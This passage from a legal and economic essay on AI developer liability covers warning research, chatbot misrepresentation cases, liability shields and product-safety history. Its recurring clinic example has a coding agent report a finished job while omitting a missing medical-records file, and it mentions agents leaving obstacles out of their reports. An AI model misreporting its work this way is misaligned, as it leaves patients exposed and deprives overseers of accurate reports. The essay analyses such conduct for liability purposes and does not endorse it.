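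But some warnings do change what people do. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million warnings that browsers had shown to real users. When warned that a site might contain malicious software or be trying to steal their passwords, only about a tenth of Firefox users and a quarter of Chrome users continued to the site. These warnings appear at the moment of danger, fill the screen and offer an easy way back. But users clicked through 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates, which often concern harmless errors.

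Doctors often override software warnings about dangerous prescriptions. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found override rates between 49 and 96 percent. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two American hospitals that used the same information about drug interactions. One ranked its alerts by severity, and the other showed them all in the same way. Doctors accepted 100 percent of the most serious alerts at the hospital with ranking and 34 percent at the other. For moderately serious alerts, the figures were 29 and 10 percent.

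The figure was 100 percent because the software blocked those prescriptions, which is more a safer design than a warning. The moderately serious alerts are fairer evidence against Latin, since doctors could ignore them. Ranking almost tripled the share of these that doctors accepted, though they still ignored about seven in ten.

The learned intermediary doctrine rests on the idea that a trained professional is the right person to warn. General training in AI does not seem to be enough to prepare professionals for that role. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, whose suggestions contained deliberate errors for one of the two groups. That group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped, but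 it did not fully protect the physicians. A warning that a tool overestimates doses for patients with failing kidneys would give a doctor a much better chance of catching the error than a general course on AI.

Evidence that people ignore warnings can also hurt claimants. In a failure-to-warn case, the developer could cite the same experiments to argue that even an adequate warning would not have prevented the injury. Some states help claimants by presuming that people would have followed an adequate warning. New Jersey's highest court adopted this presumption in *Coffman v. Keene Corp.* (1993), an asbestos case. Developers can rebut the presumption, but a developer that argues that nobody reads warnings will struggle to rely on its own warning as a defense to a design claim.

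### Does a customer have to double-check?

A Canadian tribunal considered this question in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that the chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada did not allow claims after travel and refused to pay.

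Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer included a link to a page with the correct policy. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another, or how Moffatt could have known which part to believe. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

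The reasoning resembles the Munich court's use of the "front-page reader", who is entitled to take a clear statement at face value. But Rivers did not hold that people may always trust a chatbot. Air Canada sets its own fares, so a customer who asks Air Canada has gone to the best source, while someone who asks ChatGPT about those fares can check with the airline. A developer could also point to a notice telling users to check, whereas the decision in *Moffatt* did not depend on any warning about accuracy. Moffatt also used Air Canada's chatbot in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so that chatbot probably did not run on a large language model.

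A German appeal court in Hamm reached a similar result in 2026. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) explains that a consumer organisation sued Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company run by two doctors, under the law against misleading business practices. The company's chatbot had allegedly told people that the doctors were specialists in aesthetic medicine or in plastic and aesthetic surgery, which was false.

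The Hamm court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party and ordered an end to the false claims. It held the doctors responsible regardless of the chatbot's training data. German law prohibits advertising that is likely to mislead, so the consumer organisation did not need to find a patient who had believed the claims. A duty on customers to double-check would therefore have been even harder to apply here than in Moffatt's case. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and DLA Piper reported in June that the case was still on appeal.

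Professionals get less sympathy than ordinary users when they fail to check what an AI tool tells them. In September 2025 Singapore's High Court penalised a lawyer who had filed case citations invented by an AI tool, and called the failure to verify them "improper, unreasonable and negligent". *Chatbot glitches* (2025), a Business Times article by the lawyers P Sivakumar and Dillion Chua, argues that it may be just as negligent for a bank or a shop to let a chatbot make unverified statements to customers. It advises companies to link each answer to the actual policy. That is sensible, but Air Canada's chatbot had included such a link and the airline still lost its case.

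Air Canada and Aesthetify were both deployers, and neither decision settles what the developer of the technology behind a chatbot would owe. In the clinic example, the clinic could cite *Moffatt* against the programmer, who had told the clinic that the job was done. The programmer would have more trouble using the decision against OpenAI. A court would probably expect someone paid to move medical records to count the files, since that person is closer to the Singapore lawyer than to a grieving airline passenger.

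## Whether a shield weakens the incentive to fix the failure

A developer deciding whether to fix a failure compares the cost of the fix with the losses it would otherwise have to pay for. A shield removes those losses from the comparison without reducing the harm. If a warning is enough to end the developer's liability, it can therefore be the cheapest option even when few users act on it.

### A worked example

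Suppose a hypothetical AI system has a failure that causes $50 million of harm a year. Fixing it would cost $20 million a year and remove 80 percent of the harm. A warning would cost $1 million a year and prevent 20 percent of whatever harm remains.

| What the developer does | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $50 million | $50 million |
| Warning alone | $1 million | $40 million | $41 million |
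| Fix alone | $20 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| Fix and warning | $21 million | $8 million | $29 million |

A developer that has to pay for all the remaining harm bears all the costs in the last column, so it both issues the warning and makes the fix. If the warning alone brings complete immunity, the developer spends $1 million on the warning and skips the fix. This saves it $28 million a year but leaves other people with $40 million of uncompensated harm, a net loss of $12 million a year.

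The fix stops being worthwhile only if the warning averts more than half of the remaining harm. If the warning averts a share *w*, adding the fix prevents a further $40 million × (1 − *w*) of harm, at a cost of $20 million. In the experiment most favourable to general notices about AI errors, a reminder to verify cut reliance on wrong advice by only about a fifth.

A shield also doesn't reduce safety if the fix costs more than the harm it would prevent. With the warning in place, the fix prevents $32 million of harm. If it cost $35 million, even a fully liable developer would warn about the failure but not fix it, so the shield would change only who bears the loss.

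The example assumes that the developer pays whether or not it was careful. Under a negligence rule, a court that knew these figures would find the developer careless for omitting the fix, and the developer would owe $40 million. If it fixed the failure and warned, it would owe nothing for the remaining $8 million, so it would again choose both. Hylton (2013), in *The Law and Economics of Products Liability*, notes that the two rules give roughly the same incentive to take care, at least before accounting for legal costs and court errors.

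### What the example leaves out

Many victims never sue. A developer will spend $20 million to prevent $32 million of harm only if it expects to pay for at least 62.5 percent of that harm. If half the victims never claim, it saves money by leaving the failure alone, even with no shield. The share who claim may be much lower than half. In 1991 Russell Localio and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2 percent of patients injured by negligence in New York hospitals filed a malpractice claim, and people who get a wrong answer from a chatbot may never discover that it was wrong. Sharing fault with others also reduces what a developer expects to pay. A developer that expected to pay a third of the damages, which was Tesla's share before the jury added punitive damages, would not spend the $20 million.

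Some harms are larger than the developer can pay for. Suppose the $50 million is an average, and the real danger is a 1 percent chance each year of a $5 billion disaster. The warning reduces that chance to 0.8 percent. A developer with $1 billion in assets can lose only that amount, so its expected liability is $8 million a year. The fix would cut this to $1.6 million, saving the developer $6.4 million, but it would cost $20 million. Liability alone would not give this company enough reason to make the fix, so a legislature would need to require insurance or set safety rules directly.

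Lawsuits are also expensive. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, report that victims and companies together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that victims receive. In the example, a liable developer that fixes the failure and warns still pays $8 million in compensation. If legal expenses add another $8 million, the total rises from $29 million to $37 million, only $4 million less than under the shield. At $1.50 of expenses per dollar of compensation, the two totals are equal. These expenses are a serious argument for limiting liability, although cheaper procedures for small claims would also reduce them.

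Two other omitted factors favour the shield. Users who cannot sue may check the output more carefully, and a developer with full immunity can still lose customers.

### Would customers and regulators do the job?

In the example, a shielded developer would still make the fix if it protected more than $20 million a year in profit. Polinsky and Shavell think that pressure from customers and regulators already produces much of the safety that people credit to liability. Tylenol's market share fell from 35 to 5 percent after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982. Audi's American sales fell by 69 percent in the late 1980s after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves. A government study later blamed the drivers.

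Polinsky and Shavell conclude that for many widely sold products, the benefits of product liability are probably smaller than its costs, because journalists and regulators watch such products closely and injured people often have insurance. ChatGPT is very widely sold, so the argument might seem to fit it well.

The argument fits less well on closer reading. Polinsky and Shavell accept that customers react weakly when harms are rare, delayed, concealed or difficult to trace to the product. The clinic might never learn that Codex caused its missing allergy record. American regulators approve drugs and certify aircraft, but nobody has to approve a general-purpose chatbot before release. Polinsky and Shavell also limit their doubts about liability to cases where customers are harmed. They think the case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers, such as fishermen after an oil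 spill, because strangers cannot punish it by shopping elsewhere. The clinic's patient is a stranger in this sense, as are most of the patients whose claims the RISE Act would remove.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that Polinsky and Shavell have very little evidence and too much confidence in markets and regulators. They doubt that any body of law could pass the test Polinsky and Shavell apply to product liability. They also object that the analysis ignores the basic principle that someone wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold its maker to account. Polinsky and Shavell had said they were leaving fairness out. In their rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, they stood by their view that, for many products, the costs of product liability probably exceed its benefits.

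Hylton's account is more useful for AI because it identifies where markets fail. If buyers know that a $25 guard on a chainsaw prevents $100 of injuries, they will pay for it, and the maker will add it without the threat of a lawsuit. Hylton argues that product liability deals largely with products whose advantages over safer alternatives are visible but whose added risks are hidden. Buyers choose these products and discover the danger later. A coding agent fits this description because the programmer sees at once that Codex finished the job in an hour but does not see the missing file.

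A developer could answer that disclosure makes the hidden risk visible, which is in principle the best economic argument for a known-limitation defence. If programmers knew how often each coding agent omitted obstacles from its reports, they would pay more for the reliable one, and developers would compete to fix the problem. But this requires buyers to know and understand the figure, and most never open the document that contains it. Even a perfectly informed programmer might choose the cheaper agent if the patient would bear most of the harm.

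### What happened when liability rose

Polinsky and Shavell rely on studies of three industries in which lawsuits increased sharply.

- Makers of small aircraft paid $24 million in liability costs in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. Fatal accident rates kept falling, but more slowly than before.
- John Graham examined American road deaths from 1950 to 1988 and found no measurable benefit from product liability. In five case studies of vehicle defects, he concluded that liability was never necessary for a safety improvement, though it may have brought some of them sooner.
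- Lawsuits over the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987. The vaccine did not change.

These results are a good reason not to assume that more lawsuits mean more safety. But accident rates depend on much besides product design, so a modest benefit could easily go unnoticed. All three industries also had strong regulators. And the makers already faced some liability when the lawsuits increased, so adding more may have achieved little. A shield would take a developer from some liability to almost none, which could still do a lot of damage.

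The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 exempted makers of small aircraft from most claims once a plane was 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2008), Helland and Tabarrok compared aircraft before and after that age, using a sample of 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003. The maker had settled the design years earlier, so any change at 18 had to come from the owners and pilots. After losing the right to sue, they flew less, especially at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6 percent, according to the published estimate Tabarrok gives in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

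This is good evidence that users take more care when they bear the loss, but weak evidence of how a shield would affect AI developers. The study's method depends on the product's design staying constant, and an AI developer can change its model at any time. Pilots also risk their own lives and have trained to manage the danger, whereas the programmer in the clinic example risks somebody else's life.

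Liability can even make people less safe if it keeps new products off the market. In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) attribute a 90 percent fall in sales of new small aircraft to rising liability costs. Owners kept flying old planes, and they estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Recession and high interest rates also hurt aircraft sales in those years, so liability may explain less of the fall than they suggest. The problem should be smaller for chatbots, because a developer can move every user to a safer model overnight, while an aircraft can stay in service for half a century.

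### Medical implants and the companies that supplied them

Medical implants provide the clearest evidence that liability can block useful products. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic. Similar lawsuits followed over silicone breast implants. DuPont and other large suppliers had long warned device makers that they took no responsibility for testing whether their materials were safe in implants, but these warnings did not prevent the lawsuits. Many suppliers stopped selling to implant makers.

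Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured what happened next by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failures of those implants could have discouraged inventors. Patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36 percent relative to other devices, while the suppliers' patenting of plastics did not fall. They estimated the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the injuries that some of those devices might have caused.

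In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo suggest the same thing could happen in AI, where a few large companies supply many small ones. A model developer that earned $50,000 a year from a medical start-up, and could face a $10 million claim if the start-up failed, might refuse medical customers.

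That supports a narrow exemption for a developer whose model worked as described and whose customer built something unsafe with it, but it gives little support to a shield for failures of the model itself. DuPont's plastic had many safe uses, and DuPont did not control the shape of a jaw implant made from it. By contrast, only the developer can retrain a language model that invents a drug dose.

### Medical devices during and after lawsuits

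A second study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020 to examine companies sued over their own products. During large-scale litigation over a type of device, which lasted about seven years on average, a company was about 40 percent less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type. The litigation did not hurt its other products or slow its patenting, and applications recovered within about two years after the litigation ended.

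The new devices also seem to have been safer. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems reported with devices that companies introduced during the litigation, and an even smaller share with devices introduced afterwards. During the lawsuits, a larger share of the companies' patents concerned safety. Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients used each device, so they could not calculate injury rates, but both measures suggest that liability pushed research towards safety.

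The law may be partly causing the delay. Galasso and Luo found that new products returned when the litigation ended, however long it had lasted, and people in the industry told them that companies feared a redesign would serve as evidence against the old device. AI developers may have the same fear, but the makers of ChatGPT and Character.AI have changed their products while lawsuits were pending.

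Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA kept 5.8 million reports of medical device problems out of its public database. Galasso and Luo found that public reports predicted litigation, while the hidden ones did not. Publishing failures can increase the pressure on a company because it helps victims and their lawyers recognise a pattern. A shield that brought more failures into the open would lose that benefit, because suing over them would be useless.

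American medical devices also provide a natural test of immunity. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred most state-law claims against devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found that approvals then rose in high-risk device categories relative to low-risk ones, apparently because companies would now bear less of the risk. Some of the extra devices may have been worth having, since a risky device can save a patient who has no better option. But device makers gained immunity by persuading a regulator that the device was reasonably safe and effective, which the RISE Act would not require of AI developers.

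### Cigarette warnings

For decades, cigarette makers had a partial shield based on disclosure. From 1966, federal law required every pack to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". A 1969 law strengthened the wording and stopped states from imposing their own requirements "based on smoking and health" on the advertising of cigarettes that carried the label.

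Rose Cipollone started smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. In her family's lawsuit, the jury found that the cigarette manufacturer Liggett should have warned her before 1966. It also put 80 percent of the responsibility on her for knowingly taking the risk, which defeated that claim under New Jersey law. Her husband won $400,000 because Liggett had broken promises in its advertising, but an appeals court overturned the award.

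In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the US Supreme Court's lead opinion held that the 1969 law barred claims that cigarette manufacturers' post-1969 advertising should have included more or clearer warnings, but not claims over broken promises or deliberate fraud. The manufacturers conceded that the law did not generally excuse them from using a demonstrably safer design. The law shielded them from one kind of claim, a much narrower protection than the immunity in the RISE Act.

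Cigarettes did change, but little of the change was due to the warning label. Filter cigarettes grew from about 1 percent of American sales in 1950 to about half in 1960 because press reports about cancer had frightened smokers. No pack carried a warning yet. Manufacturers later sold brands that produced less tar in machine tests. In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute found no convincing evidence that these changes had improved public health, partly because people inhaled more deeply to get the same nicotine. Customers wanted a safer product but could not tell whether they were getting one, which is the market failure Hylton describes.

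Fear of liability may also have kept a better product off the market. In the 1970s Liggett developed a cigarette whose tar caused far fewer tumours when researchers painted it on mice. James Mold, who helped lead that research, testified for the Cipollone family that Liggett's lawyers had resisted selling the cigarette because doing so could help smokers sue over the existing brands. A full shield would have removed that worry, but also much of the reason to look for a safer cigarette.

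Direct regulation had a clearer effect on fires started by dropped cigarettes. In 1987 a federal study group found that it was technically feasible to make a cigarette less likely to ignite furniture, but the companies did not adopt such a design across their brands until states required it, beginning with New York in 2004.

For decades, the large cigarette manufacturers printed the required warning, publicly disputed that smoking caused cancer, and told juries that smokers had known the danger all along. This history shows how a company can use a compulsory warning, but not how many lives a different liability rule would have saved, because nobody had a fix that removed 80 percent of the harm without losing customers.

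### What AI companies changed after lawsuits

OpenAI and Character Technologies both added protections for young users after families sued them. OpenAI's parental controls let parents link to a teenager's account, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off some features and receive an alert if the system detects signs of possible self-harm. Character Technologies stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

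| Change | Lawsuits | Other pressure or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI announces a pop-up with a suicide hotline, October 2024 | Megan Garcia sued the same day. | The company said it had already introduced the pop-up. |
| OpenAI launches parental controls, September 2025 | The Raine family had sued in August. | The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children, and the Senate held a hearing. |
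| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors, November 2025 | Garcia's case was pending, and more families had sued in September. | California had passed a law on companion chatbots, and senators had proposed banning them for minors. |
| OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT, February 2026 | Seven more suits over ChatGPT had followed in November. | OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. |

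Almost every change that followed the lawsuits also followed news coverage, official inquiries or new bills, so the timing alone doesn't show that the lawsuits caused it. Some of the work also began earlier. OpenAI said on the day the Raines sued that parental controls were coming, so it had probably planned them already. When Character Technologies announced its limits on minors, it cited questions from regulators and recent news reports. But a company defending lawsuits has a reason not to credit them, so its explanation isn't conclusive.

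Meta's conduct suggests that publicity can be enough to make a developer address a failure. In August 2025, about two weeks after Reuters revealed internal rules that had let Meta's chatbots flirt with children, the company said it was training the chatbots not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers. A senator had opened an investigation by then, so political pressure may have mattered as much as the coverage.

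Timing can also make liability look less important than it is. A company that expects to be sued may repair a failure before anyone is hurt, leaving no lawsuit to link to the repair. To separate the effect of liability from that of publicity, researchers would need to compare developers that faced the same publicity but different legal risks, or read the internal messages in which managers decided what to change. Galasso and Luo could compare 45 device makers across hundreds of product types, but only a handful of companies run large chatbots. All of those in the table could be held liable when they made their changes, so the table can't show what a shielded developer would have done.

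The content of the changes is more informative than their dates. Parental alerts and age limits reduce harm even if nobody reads a warning, and the companies could evidently afford both.

### Three rules compared

The invented example gives a different bill under each of three liability rules.

| Rule | What the developer chooses | Developer pays | Harm without compensation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
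| Full immunity for a published warning | Warning alone | $1 million | $40 million | $41 million |
| Immunity only where no reasonable fix exists | Fix and warning | $21 million | $8 million | $29 million |
| No immunity, and liability for all harm | Fix and warning | $29 million | $0 | $29 million |

Under the second rule, the developer has to make the $20 million fix to earn its immunity, and victims bear the $8 million in harm that no reasonable measure would prevent. Under the third rule, the developer makes the same fix but also compensates those victims, and the legal expenses of doing so could raise the total to $37 million. The second rule is preferable if only the total matters, but someone who thinks a company should pay for the injuries it causes would accept some extra cost for the third.

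The second rule is close to what American negligence and design-defect law already require. A statute could make the result more predictable, but it would otherwise give a careful developer little that it doesn't already have.

It also depends on courts recognising a reasonable fix. A developer that skips the $20 million fix owes $40 million if the court finds the fix reasonable and nothing if it doesn't, so it will pay for the fix only if it expects to lose more than half the time. Polinsky and Shavell point out that courts, like customers and regulators, may overlook a worthwhile precaution because they lack information about how well it works. The developer usually has that information, so courts would overlook fewer worthwhile fixes if the statute made the developer prove that no reasonable fix existed.

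The problem is harder when nobody has found a fix yet. Suppose finding one would take $5 million of research. A developer liable for all harm pays $41 million in the first year if it only warns, and $34 million if it does the research and then takes both precautions, so it has a reason to do the research. Under the second rule, the developer pays $1 million while the failure remains unfixable. Finding the fix would end its immunity and raise its costs to $26 million, so it saves money by not doing the research.

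A court could reduce this problem by counting any fix that reasonable research would have found, but victims would struggle to prove what the research would have found, as they do with safety tests that nobody ran. They would have little trouble in the case of the clinic's missing allergy records, because writing a program to compare two lists of files takes no research.
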